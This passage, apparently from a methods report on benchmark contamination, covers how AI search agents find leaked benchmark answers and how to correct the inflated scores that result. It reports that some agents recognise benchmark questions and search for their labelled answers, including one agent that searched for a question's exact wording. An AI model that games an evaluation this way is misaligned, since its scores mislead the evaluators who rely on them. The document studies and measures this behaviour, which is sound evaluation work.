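Wang and colleagues measured each of the three levels separately. In their main experiment, they ran Tongyi DeepResearch on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. They left out the shorter half of the MMLU and MedMCQA questions because shorter questions were more likely to test only factual recall.

The table shows the share of questions on which each level occurred at least once. The last column shows how often the agent also reached an explicit answer on questions where it had received benchmark metadata.

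| Benchmark and year | Questions | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer | Metadata questions that reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 2020 | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| MMLU (medical), 2021 | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 25.9% |
| MedMCQA, 2022 | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| MedXpertQA, 2025 | 2,450 | 40.6% | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry), 2025 | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
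| Medbullets, 2025 | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rates on older benchmarks to the longer time that copies have been online. But age alone does not predict the rate well. MedQA is the oldest of the six benchmarks, yet the agent found answers to a smaller share of its questions than it did for Medbullets. Medbullets' questions also predate its release, since a study service had posted them on Twitter in 2022 and 2023. MedMCQA stands out partly because the agent took the most turns on it. It accounts for 507 of the 618 questions with an explicit answer leak, so overall conclusions about such leaks depend heavily on this one benchmark.

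Wang and colleagues also report that metadata leaks were more likely to lead to an explicit answer than to question context, and suggest using metadata as an early warning. The question counts fit the first claim on four benchmarks, but on Medbullets and the Humanity's Last Exam questions, more questions had a context leak than an answer leak. Using metadata as a warning would also raise many false alarms. On MedXpertQA, agents never reached a leaked answer on about 98% of the questions with a metadata leak.

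### Accuracy at each level

The next table places each question in the column for its most severe leak. The number of questions is in brackets.

| Benchmark | No leak | Metadata only | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.8% (872) | 88.0% (351) | 68.8% (16) | 97.1% (34) |
| MMLU (medical) | 94.2% (382) | 94.7% (114) | 100% (6) | 97.6% (42) |
| MedMCQA | 90.2% (533) | 84.4% (934) | 61.7% (115) | 94.9% (507) |
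| MedXpertQA | 37.6% (1,456) | 44.3% (971) | No questions | 73.9% (23) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20.8% (77) | 27.3% (66) | 0% (3) | 100% (3) |
| Medbullets | 74.4% (203) | 80.2% (81) | 60.0% (5) | 88.9% (9) |

Metadata alone had no consistent effect. Compared with questions without a leak, accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two, by at most 7 points.

Accuracy was often lower when question context leaked. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered 61.7% of questions with context leaks, compared with 84.4% of those with only metadata leaks. MedQA shows a similar gap, but it is based on just 16 questions. The other benchmarks have too few context leaks to be informative.

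Accuracy was higher with an explicit answer than without a leak on all six benchmarks. The difference was largest where the agent had the most room to improve. It was 36 points on MedXpertQA, but only 3 to 5 points on MedQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, where the agent answered over 90% of the unleaked questions correctly. The perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam is based on three questions, so it is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 29%.

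On MedMCQA questions where the agent found an explicit answer, it was correct 97.53% of the time when it had no separate context leak (324 questions) and 90.16% of the time when it had one (183 questions). Pages that repeated the question without the right answer may have misled the agent, or the questions with both kinds of leak may have been harder, so it kept searching.

Leaked answers explain at most part of the benefit of web search. On MedXpertQA, search raised the agent's score from 28.45% to 40.61%, but the agent found leaked answers to only 23 questions and got 17 of them right. Even if it would have failed all 17 without the leaks, the leaks would explain only 0.7 of the 12 points. On MedMCQA, search added 15 points and the agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the questions, so leaks could have contributed far more.

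### Before and after a leak

A leak should have its clearest effect on the turns right after it. Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the agent's provisional answer on the turn of the leak and one turn later.

| Benchmark | After metadata | After question context | After an explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 48.44% → 30.94% | 4.55% → 22.73% | 7.69% → 89.74% |
| MMLU (medical) | 52.67% → 36.89% | 18.52% → 48.15% | 17.86% → 82.14% |
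| MedMCQA | 27.71% → 16.62% | 14.24% → 25.66% | 19.25% → 79.45% |
| MedXpertQA | 7.06% → 6.20% | One leak only | 8% → 48% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.90% → 7.81% | 0% → 0% | 20% → 100% |
| Medbullets | 25.34% → 16.22% | 0% → 11.11% | 0% → 80% |

On MedQA, the agent found an explicit answer on 39 turns. Its provisional answer was correct on 3 of those turns and on 35 of the 39 turns that followed. Part of the rise may come from the agent deciding to answer at all, since turns without a provisional answer count as incorrect.

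The same counting rule applies to context leaks, but MedQA accuracy rose by only 18 points after those, compared with 82 after an explicit answer. The rule alone is therefore unlikely to explain the larger rise.

The rule may also explain why accuracy fell on every benchmark after metadata leaks. An agent that has just received search results often opens a page next without stating an answer, and that turn counts as a failure.

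### What the hazard ratios add

Two neighbouring turns are a short window. To use whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues fitted a Cox model, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long it takes for something to happen. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer. The hazard is the chance that this happens on a given turn, if it has not happened already. The model is

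*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁(*t*) + β₂*x*₂(*t*) + β₃*x*₃(*t*))

where *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard on turn *t* without any leak. Each *x* stands for one level and switches from 0 to 1 when that level first occurs. The hazard ratio for a level is exp(β), the hazard after such a leak divided by the hazard without it, with the other two levels unchanged. A ratio above 1 means that the agent was more likely to reach a correct answer on each remaining turn.

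A second set of models tested whether question context made an explicit answer leak more likely, with the first such leak as the event. "NS" marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Metadata, then correct | Context, then correct | Explicit answer, then correct | Context, then explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 4.21 | 2.95 |
| MMLU (medical) | 0.45 | 0.78 (NS) | 2.21 | 3.51 |
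| MedMCQA | 0.62 | 0.72 | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.85 | 2.99 (NS) | 2.49 | Not reported |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.06 (NS) | 0.94 (NS) | 8.92 | 2.12 (NS) |
| Medbullets | 0.78 (NS) | 1.10 (NS) | 2.20 (NS) | 6.74 |

For explicit answers, the ratios range from 2.20 to 8.92, and all but the Medbullets result are significant. The highest ratio, which comes from five leaks, is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.46 to 32.35. The MedMCQA ratio of 2.27 is much more precise, with an interval of 2.03 to 2.53.

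The ratios for question context followed by an explicit answer range from 2.12 to 6.74, and all are significant except the one for Humanity's Last Exam. On MedMCQA, the agent found an explicit answer for 61% of the questions with a context leak and for 26% of those with metadata but no context leak.

A hazard ratio of 2 means that an agent is about twice as likely to reach the correct answer on each turn, not twice as likely to succeed overall. If a leak raises the chance on each turn from 10% to 20%, the chance of success over ten turns rises from 65% to 89%, which is only 1.4 times as high. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, warn that people often confuse hazard ratios with ratios of overall probability.

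A hazard ratio is hard to interpret as a causal effect, even in a randomised trial, because the comparison on each turn includes only cases where the event has not yet happened, and these change over time. By turn ten, the agent has solved many of the easy questions. If leaks speed up some answers, the questions still unsolved after a leak may differ in difficulty from those still unsolved without one.

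Leaks also result from the agent's own searches, so they are not random. *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data* calls variables "internal" when the subjects' own behaviour produces them. An agent that is far from an answer may run more searches and so collect more metadata, which could explain why the metadata ratios are mostly below 1. On MMLU and MedXpertQA, the agent's final answer was correct more often on questions with metadata, even though its chance of reaching a correct answer on each turn was lower. Metadata may therefore be a sign of a slow search rather than its cause.

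### Commercial agents with and without search

Wang and colleagues also report the accuracy of the three commercial agents they tested on 100 MedQA questions, with and without search where both settings were available.

| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu | 0% | Not available | 87% |

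Gemini visited leaked answers for 60 questions, but it scored only 2 points higher with search than without it. If it could solve 97% of the leaked questions without search, the leaks could have helped on only about two of them. A difference of two questions in 100 could also be due to chance.

Despite the small difference, the 97% may also have been contaminated, because MedQA had been public for years and Gemini could have learned some of the questions in training.

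The sample was small because of cost. Wang and colleagues spent $858 on the study, $200 of it on Gemini. They suggest that Step found fewer leaks because its search service focuses on Chinese sources. The three agents differ in both model and search engine, so the table does not show which caused the differences in leakage.

### Did the leaks cause the higher accuracy?

Wang and colleagues assume that the groups of questions they compare are about equally difficult, but there are reasons to doubt this. Hard questions lead to longer searches, which give the agent more chances to find a leak. This would make the leaks seem less helpful than they were. Popular textbook questions may be both easier and more widely copied, which would make the leaks seem more helpful than they were.

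Blocking the leaks and repeating the questions avoids most of this problem. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for five agents on BrowseComp in *Glasseek*. They counted a run as leaked if the agent had targeted benchmark material and a language model judged that the text it received closely matched the question. This count combines leaks of question context with leaks of explicit answers. They then blocked dataset sites, code repositories, and searches or web addresses that contained a benchmark's name.

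In the table, the gap is the difference in accuracy between leaked questions and the other questions in the original run, and the drop is the change in accuracy on the leaked questions after blocking. Accuracy on the other questions can be calculated from the published overall scores.

| Agent | Leaked runs | Accuracy on leaked questions | After blocking | Gap to other questions | Drop after blocking |
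|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 31.8 points | 45.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 22.6 points | 26.9 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 17.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 17.4 points | 4.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 6.6 points | 25.9 points |

The simple gap underestimated the effect of leaks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at about a quarter of the drop after blocking, because the leaked questions were much harder for this agent than the rest. It overestimated the effect for Apodex-mini, at more than three times the drop. Both agents had few leaked questions, roughly 27 and 42, so the exact ratios mean little. But an evaluator clearly cannot tell from a 17-point gap alone whether leaks added 5 points or 12.

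Blocking lowered overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Agents-A1 fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, which put it behind Glasseeker-9B at 61.6%. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker-9B, so they had an interest in the result, and they give no leakage rate for their own agent.

A rerun has weaknesses too. Agents vary from run to run, so evaluators should also repeat the questions with the leaks still open to see how much accuracy changes by chance. Blocking can remove legitimate pages or send the search in a different direction. And even when an agent finds an obvious leak, it may not have needed it. Pang and colleagues reproduce a run in which an agent had to find the years an author worked as a probation officer. The agent guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and received the labelled answer, but it had already found the same years in independent sources.

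Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, ran a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of including the answer in a document. They gave three models the same 135 HotPotQA questions under three conditions. In the first, the models had only the benchmark's own documents. In the second, one document also stated the correct answer. In the third, the same document instead stated a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. Each model accessed the documents in four ways, including through a search tool and as messages from another agent.

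| Model | No added answer | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Since the questions were the same in every condition, their difficulty cannot explain the differences. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Part of that gap arose because the wrong answer lowered accuracy. Compared with no added answer, the correct answer raised scores by 11.3 to 18.0 points.

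The experiment shows that supplying an answer can raise accuracy, but it does not measure how much leaks on the open web raise it. The models were small and fairly old, and the selected questions mostly had short answers. The planted text was a sentence, while a real leak is more likely to be a copy of the test or a forum thread.

In a smaller experiment with 36 questions, Luo and Peng split the answer between two documents. One referred to the answer by a code, and the other explained what the code stood for. Neither document was enough by itself, but the two models tested scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct information than with the wrong information. On the open web, a detector that checks one page at a time for a question and its label would miss such a leak.

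## Correcting a score for contamination

A correction estimates what the same system would have scored without the leak. Every such estimate depends on two quantities, the share of items that leaked and the average gain on those items:

inflation = *f* × (*a* − *c*)

Contamination raises an agent's score by *f* × (*a* − *c*), where *f* is the share of items on which the agent received leaked material, *a* is its accuracy on those items, and *c* is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. For example, a hypothetical agent that copied 60 of 100 labels, and could have solved 80% of those 60 items without the leak, gains 0.6 × (100 − 80) = 12 points.

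For Sonar Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, Han and colleagues measured a leak rate of 3.36% and a drop of 15 points after blocking. Multiplying the two gives an inflation of 0.0336 × 15, or about 0.5 points. This estimate is fairly robust, since even a 30-point drop would mean an inflation of only 1 point.

Han and colleagues suggest that leaks on 3% of questions could decide which model leads this benchmark, noting that OpenAI's o3 beat o4-mini by only 2.2 points. To produce a lead that large, the leaks would have to raise one model's accuracy on the leaked questions by about 65 points without helping the other at all. They could more easily reverse a lead of half a point.

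A run's records provide *f* and *a*, but not *c*, because the agent never attempted those items without the leak. Correction methods differ mainly in what they use for *c*.

The formula also assumes that a leak on one item does not affect the others. This assumption is usually reasonable for run-time leaks, because the harness normally starts each item afresh. It can fail for training-time contamination, as it did with Spiesberger and colleagues' mystery stories, where accuracy rose just as much on the half the model had not seen.

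### Five corrections and their assumptions

| Correction | Value used for *c* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the leaked items | The agent's accuracy on the other items | The leaked items may be easier or harder than the rest |
| Give them zero credit | 0% | The agent could probably have solved some of them |
| Credit them at an estimated clean rate | A rate from another run, such as one without search | The other run may lack help that the agent could properly use |
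| Block the source and rerun | The agent's accuracy in the new run | The block may miss some copies or remove legitimate material |
| Test altered versions of the tasks | The agent's accuracy on the altered tasks | The changes may make the tasks harder, or leave them familiar |

If two agents found different leaks, dropping the leaked items leaves each agent with a score on a different set of questions, which makes the scores harder to compare. The evaluator can avoid this by dropping an item for both agents if it leaked to either.

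Giving zero credit for leaked items, as the Anti-Hack score also does, prevents leaks from inflating the score, provided the evaluator found them all. This is most unfair to strong agents, because they would have solved most of the leaked items anyway.

Pang and colleagues reran five BrowseComp agents with leaks blocked, which allows a comparison of these methods. In calculations from their published figures, dropping the leaked questions gives a score within 0.5 points of the rerun for four agents and 1.5 points above it for Agents-A1. Giving those questions zero credit produces scores 1.1 to 5.8 points below the rerun. The rerun is not a perfect standard, but on this evidence dropping the questions is a much better approximation than giving them zero credit.

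Altered tasks are mainly useful against training-time contamination, where there is no source to block. They are also much cheaper than writing new questions. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a cost of over $120,000 for the 448 questions in GPQA. They tested 20 ways of altering benchmark questions, such as replacing words with synonyms, translating the text, adding wrong options, or having a language model write a new question on a related idea.

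To know the true effect of contamination, they started with 14 models and kept the 10 that passed three contamination tests on all five benchmarks. They then deliberately trained these models on the benchmarks. In a mild version, they mixed the test questions with 20,000 ordinary training examples. In an intensive version, they trained on the test questions alone, three times over. They scored each way of altering the questions on two measures:

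- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the original and altered versions.
- Contamination resistance is the share of altered questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

Both measures compare results question by question, because equal totals can be misleading. Suppose a clean model solves questions 1 and 2 of a five-question test, and a contaminated model solves the altered versions of questions 4 and 5. Both score 40%, but their results match only on question 3, so the altered test may be measuring something different from the original.

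No method of altering the questions was significantly more resistant to contamination across all five benchmarks than leaving them unchanged, and none scored well on both resistance and fidelity. This seriously limits the use of altered questions to correct a score. If resistance is low, the altered score still contains some of the inflation, and if fidelity is low, the difference between the original and altered scores partly reflects a change in the task.

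These results come from models with 3 to 34 billion parameters answering exam-style questions, and many of the alterations were slight. Coding tasks with changed requirements, like those in MaxxBench, may resist memorisation better. If the changes also make the tasks harder, an evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the drop in score of a model that cannot have seen the originals. For example, if the suspect model drops 16 points and the clean one drops 10, familiarity with the originals explains roughly 6 points.

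### MedMCQA under four assumptions

The choice of correction matters most when many items have leaked. In Wang and colleagues' test of Tongyi DeepResearch on MedMCQA, the agent found an explicit answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24.3%).

The accuracies for the separate groups of questions imply that the agent answered 1,821 of the 2,089 questions correctly, or 87.2%. The paper reports 87.34%, which no whole number of correct answers would give, but the difference is too small to matter here. The agent answered 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly, which leaves 1,340 correct answers on the other 1,582.

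- Dropping the leaked questions gives 1,340 / 1,582 = 84.7%.
- With search turned off, the agent scored 72.47% on the whole benchmark. At that rate it would have solved about 367 of the leaked questions, which gives (1,340 + 367) / 2,089 = 81.7%.
- Zero credit gives 1,340 / 2,089 = 64.1%.

The table compares these results with the same calculation for the 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent found explicit answers to three of those questions and got all three right.

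| Treatment of leaked questions | MedMCQA | Implied inflation | Humanity's Last Exam | Implied inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | | 24.8% | |
| Drop them | 84.7% | 2.5 points | 23.3% | 1.5 points |
| Credit them at the no-search rate | 81.7% | 5.4 points | 23.1% | 1.7 points |
| Give zero credit | 64.1% | 23.0 points | 22.8% | 2.0 points |

The corrected MedMCQA scores span more than 20 points because the leaked questions make up almost a quarter of the test. Changing the assumed clean accuracy by 10 points changes the corrected score by 2.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2% of the questions leaked, so the corrections differ by at most half a point.

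Much of the MedMCQA range is implausible. An agent that solves 72% of the benchmark without search would be very unlikely to fail all 507 leaked questions, so the zero-credit score greatly underestimates its ability.

The other two corrections differ in how much they assume search would have helped on the leaked questions without the leaks. If those questions were as hard as the rest, using the no-search rate assumes that search would not have helped at all, while dropping the questions assumes that it would have helped as much as it did on the others. The true benefit is probably somewhere in between, which puts the inflation at 2.5 to 5.4 points.

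The inflation could be below 2.5 points if the leaked questions were easier than the rest, or above 5.4 if they were harder. An evaluator could check this by looking up the agent's score on those 507 questions with search turned off, instead of using its average over the whole benchmark.

Accounting for leaks that the detector missed would lower all of these estimates. On Medbullets, the detector missed about one leak in six. If it missed the same share on MedMCQA, about 100 more questions had leaked answers. Assuming that the agent got 95% of those right, dropping them too would lower the corrected score from 84.7% to 84.0%, while giving them zero credit would lower the zero-credit score from 64.1% to 59.6%. Dropping leaked questions is therefore also less sensitive to detection errors.

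### The 4% figure for Humanity's Last Exam

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that search-time contamination can inflate performance "by up to 4%", a figure they attribute to the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Neither the main text nor the appendices show how they calculated it, but it matches the 4.05-point difference between the agent's overall score (24.83%) and its score on questions without metadata leakage (20.78%).

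The same subtraction gives smaller results on the other benchmarks, which fits the words "up to".

| Benchmark | Overall score minus score without metadata leakage |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.1 points |
| MedXpertQA | 3.0 points |
| Medbullets | 1.8 points |
| MMLU (medical) | 0.6 points |
| MedQA | −1.5 points |
| MedMCQA | −2.9 points |

This subtraction is an unreliable measure of inflation because it treats every question with a metadata match as contaminated. By this method, leaks lowered the MedMCQA score by almost 3 points, even though MedMCQA had by far the most leaked answers.

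The counts for Humanity's Last Exam show the same problem. The agent correctly answered 21 of the 72 questions with metadata leakage, about 6 more than it would have at the 20.78% rate. Those 6 extra answers account for the 4 points. But the agent had received a leaked label for only 3 of the 21 questions it answered correctly, and nothing more revealing than metadata for the other 18.

The leaks added at most 3/149 = 2.0 points to the agent's score, assuming it would have failed all three questions without them. Leaks that the detector missed could raise this limit. The metadata might also have helped, but the evidence for that is weak. The agent scored 27.3% on questions with only metadata and 20.8% on those without any leak. With so few questions, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −8 to +20 points.

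The largest inflation in the study was therefore probably on MedMCQA and not on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Two ways of revising a BrowseComp score

Anthropic used two of these corrections when it revised Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in March 2026. It marked three flagged answers from the best single-agent run as wrong without rerunning the problems. For the team of agents, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 flagged problems.

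| | Flagged answers | Original score | Published revision | With zero credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% (zero credit) | 83.73% |
| Team of agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% (rerun) | 85.94% |

Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each system lost three answers out of 1,266. The equal drops are a coincidence, since the team had almost four times as many flagged answers. The correction method affects the team's lead, which is 2.8 points in the published revisions but 2.2 points if both systems get zero credit for flagged answers.

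Anthropic avoided a rerun by giving contaminated answers zero credit, which could not have changed the single-agent score by more than 0.24 points. With a leak rate this low, a more accurate method would have made little difference to the score. However, Anthropic re-verified only the best single-agent configuration, so its chart of scores at different token limits combines a corrected result with unchecked ones.

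For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources of leaked answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review all the transcripts for any that got through. It then checked the flagged transcripts by hand and graded confirmed cases as wrong. An improved detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The system card does not report how many cases the original detector caught, so outsiders cannot calculate the total correction or apply a different one.

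Rerunning only the successful answers, as Anthropic did for the team, can overestimate inflation. Suppose an agent solves a question in four out of five attempts, with or without a leak. If an evaluator reruns the question only after a success, the agent will fail the rerun one time in five, and this will look like an effect of the leak. To avoid this, evaluators can rerun every leaked question, including those the agent got wrong, so that chance gains offset chance losses. Han and colleagues did this, rerunning all the questions for which an agent had retrieved a Hugging Face copy.

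### Adding a confidence interval

A corrected score is still an estimate from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

and the 95% confidence interval is *s* ± 1.96 × SE.

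For MedMCQA without the leaked questions, *s* is 0.847 and *n* is 1,582. The standard error is 0.9 points, and the interval runs from 82.9% to 86.5%. This interval covers only sampling uncertainty, not uncertainty about whether dropping the questions was the right correction. The score with zero credit is almost 19 points below the interval, so an evaluator should report the results of more than one correction along with an interval. For the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the interval extends about 7 points on either side of 24.8%.

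That does not mean an inflation below 7 points is impossible to detect. The runs with and without the leak use the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. Miller recommends this paired method for comparing two models, and it works equally well for one agent under two conditions. Let *b* be the number of items the agent solved only with the source open, and *d* the number it solved only with the source blocked. Then

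inflation = (*b* − *d*) / *n*

SE ≈ √( *b* + *d* − (*b* − *d*)² / *n* ) / *n*

Suppose an agent scores 60% on 500 tasks and 57% after blocking, with 40 tasks solved only in the open run and 25 only in the blocked run. The inflation is (40 − 25)/500 = 3 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, which barely includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. Comparing the two totals without pairing the tasks would make the interval about twice as wide.

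These formulas work poorly when only a few answers change. For the team's BrowseComp revision, a better starting point is the 11 leaked problems, 3 of which failed in the rerun. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of 6% to 61% for the true failure rate. Multiplying this interval by the share of leaked problems, 11/1,266, gives an inflation of 0.05 to 0.53 percentage points. The gain on each leaked problem is very uncertain, but the effect on the total score is small either way.

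Repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Han and colleagues asked each of GPQA's 448 questions four times, giving 1,792 answers. If an agent always gave the same answer to a question, treating all 1,792 as independent would make the confidence interval half as wide as it should be. Calculating the standard error from the 448 per-question averages avoids this mistake.

Related questions cause a similar problem. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the shared passages. This matters for contamination because a page that reprints one question about a passage may well reprint the others. Evaluators can use existing software for these calculations, such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), which handles paired comparisons and repeated answers.

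### When the correction is smaller than the noise

Agents give different results from run to run even when the test stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two agent harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times.

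The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic, did not remove the variation.

If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the noisier combinations, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 1.5 = 4.2 points about one time in twenty. By this standard, the difference of under 1 point that Cursor measured for Opus 4.6 in its stricter harness could easily be noise, but the 14.1-point difference for Opus 4.8 could not. The threshold depends on the agent and the benchmark.

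Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because the benchmark could have contained other questions. Only prediction noise matters when estimating how much a leak inflated a particular score, because the questions are the same with and without the leak. Data noise also matters for claims about the agent's general ability.

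Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Sida Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for separate single-run scores to distinguish them. With paired comparisons and averaging over runs, 2 to 4 points are enough.

If a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, an evaluator would need about 70 full runs with the source open and 70 with it blocked to distinguish a half-point inflation from noise. Rerunning only the leaked items takes far fewer attempts, because the other items add no noise. For the 84 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which Sonar Pro found a copy, five open and five blocked runs would take 840 attempts and estimate the inflation to within about a quarter of a point. The evaluator would have to check that the agent found the copy again in the open runs, since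 otherwise the comparison would underestimate the original leak's effect.

Score inflation that is smaller than the noise can still matter when someone averages many runs. Averaging reduces noise because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out, but it doesn't remove the inflation from a leak that the agent keeps finding, so the average converges on the inflated score.

Run-to-run variation also complicates comparisons between original and altered tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% in all five, so its results varied on about 27% of the tasks even though the tasks stayed the same. An evaluator who runs each version once could easily mistake this variation for a lack of fidelity in the altered tasks or a sign of memorisation.

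## Deciding which claims survive and reporting them

A contaminated score can still support some claims. Even if every MedMCQA question with a leaked answer counts as wrong, Tongyi DeepResearch scores 64.1%, far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the claim that it does much better than chance still holds. The more plausible corrections give about 82% to 85%, so the results don't support the claim, suggested by its original score, that it would answer 87% of new exam questions correctly.

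*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies validity theory from psychological and educational testing to benchmark scores. It favours the view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, researchers state what must be true for their conclusion to hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Broader conclusions need stronger conditions and more evidence. For contamination, the condition is that the leak did not change the score enough to undermine the conclusion. The size of change that would do so varies with the conclusion.

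| Claim | Benchmark metadata | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves a given share of such problems | Little effect unless the agent goes on to find more | Can raise or lower the score | Score too high |
| One agent is better than another | Little effect, but a reason to check whether one of them went looking for the benchmark | Uncertain if the agents found different sources | Can reverse the order if one agent gained more |
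| Agents have improved | A rising rate may be an early sign that newer agents recognise the test | Uncertain, since newer agents may make better use of the same source | Overstates progress if newer agents gain more |
| A dangerous ability is above or below a threshold | A model that recognises the test may behave differently | May supply a step that the model could not have worked out | Can push a model over a threshold when it lacks the ability |

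### Absolute levels of ability

A claim about an agent's level is easiest to defend as a minimum. For MedMCQA, the claim that an agent correctly answers more than half of such questions holds under every correction, even one that allows for leaks the detector missed, while the claim that it answers about 85% correctly depends on which correction is right.

Metadata alone had no consistent effect on accuracy in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so an evaluator who finds only metadata can leave the score as it is. Question context can help or mislead the agent, and the evaluator can't correct the score without knowing which it did. The evaluator has to read the retrieved sources and treat any that contain the full solution as explicit answers. With explicit answers, it is safest to report a corrected range of scores and make only claims that hold across the whole range.

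Some leaks don't belong in the correction. Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only with evidence that the test exposed useful information, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent gains nothing if it opens a file of labels and ignores it, or if it copies a label and fails anyway. If the record doesn't show whether the agent used a leak, the range should cover both possibilities.

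### Rankings under equal and unequal leakage

Suppose agent A can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks by itself and agent B can solve 56%. Both copy every answer they find, and the leaked tasks are as hard as the rest.

| Answers found | Score of A | Score of B | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 56% | A by 4 points |
| 25% by both agents | 70% | 67% | A by 3 points |
| 5% by A, 25% by B | 62% | 67% | B by 5 points |

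An agent with a clean success rate *s* that finds the answers to a share *f* of the tasks gains points only on those it would have failed, so it scores *s* + *f*(1 − *s*). If *f* is the same for both agents, the difference between them becomes

(1 − *f*)(*s*_A − *s*_B)

The measured difference is smaller than the true difference, but A still ranks above B, though its lead may be too small to distinguish from noise. If A finds no answers, B overtakes it after finding just over 9% of them.

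Unequal leak rates do not always change a ranking. Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can alter the order of models, but their comparison of commercial agents contains no example. Gemini found far more leaked MedQA answers than Step did, but it could answer nearly as well without them, and it led Step by 6 points with search and 5 without. Evaluators should compare how many points each agent gained from leaks, because an agent that finds many leaks may gain few points.

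Other comparisons show large changes. Cursor's Composer, for example, fell from ninth place to last in a stricter harness. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a similar effect from training data. It ranked language models on 208 forecasting questions, some about events that had already happened when a model's training data ended, and then on 94 clean questions. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Part of this could be chance, because 94 questions give a less precise ranking than 208, and the clean questions may have differed in difficulty.

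Scores can also change a lot while barely changing the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a repaired version. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.96. The repairs were unrelated to leaks, but the result suggests that rankings are fairly robust when a fault affects all the systems in a similar way.

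Anyone comparing published scores needs to know what each agent could access. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary desktop and web software, recommends that evaluators disclose the software versions, the agent harness and the limits on retrieval. The same model can score much higher in one harness than in another.

### Progress over time

A trend compares systems that evaluators tested months or years apart, so a growing benefit from leaks can look like growing ability:

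apparent progress = real progress + change in inflation

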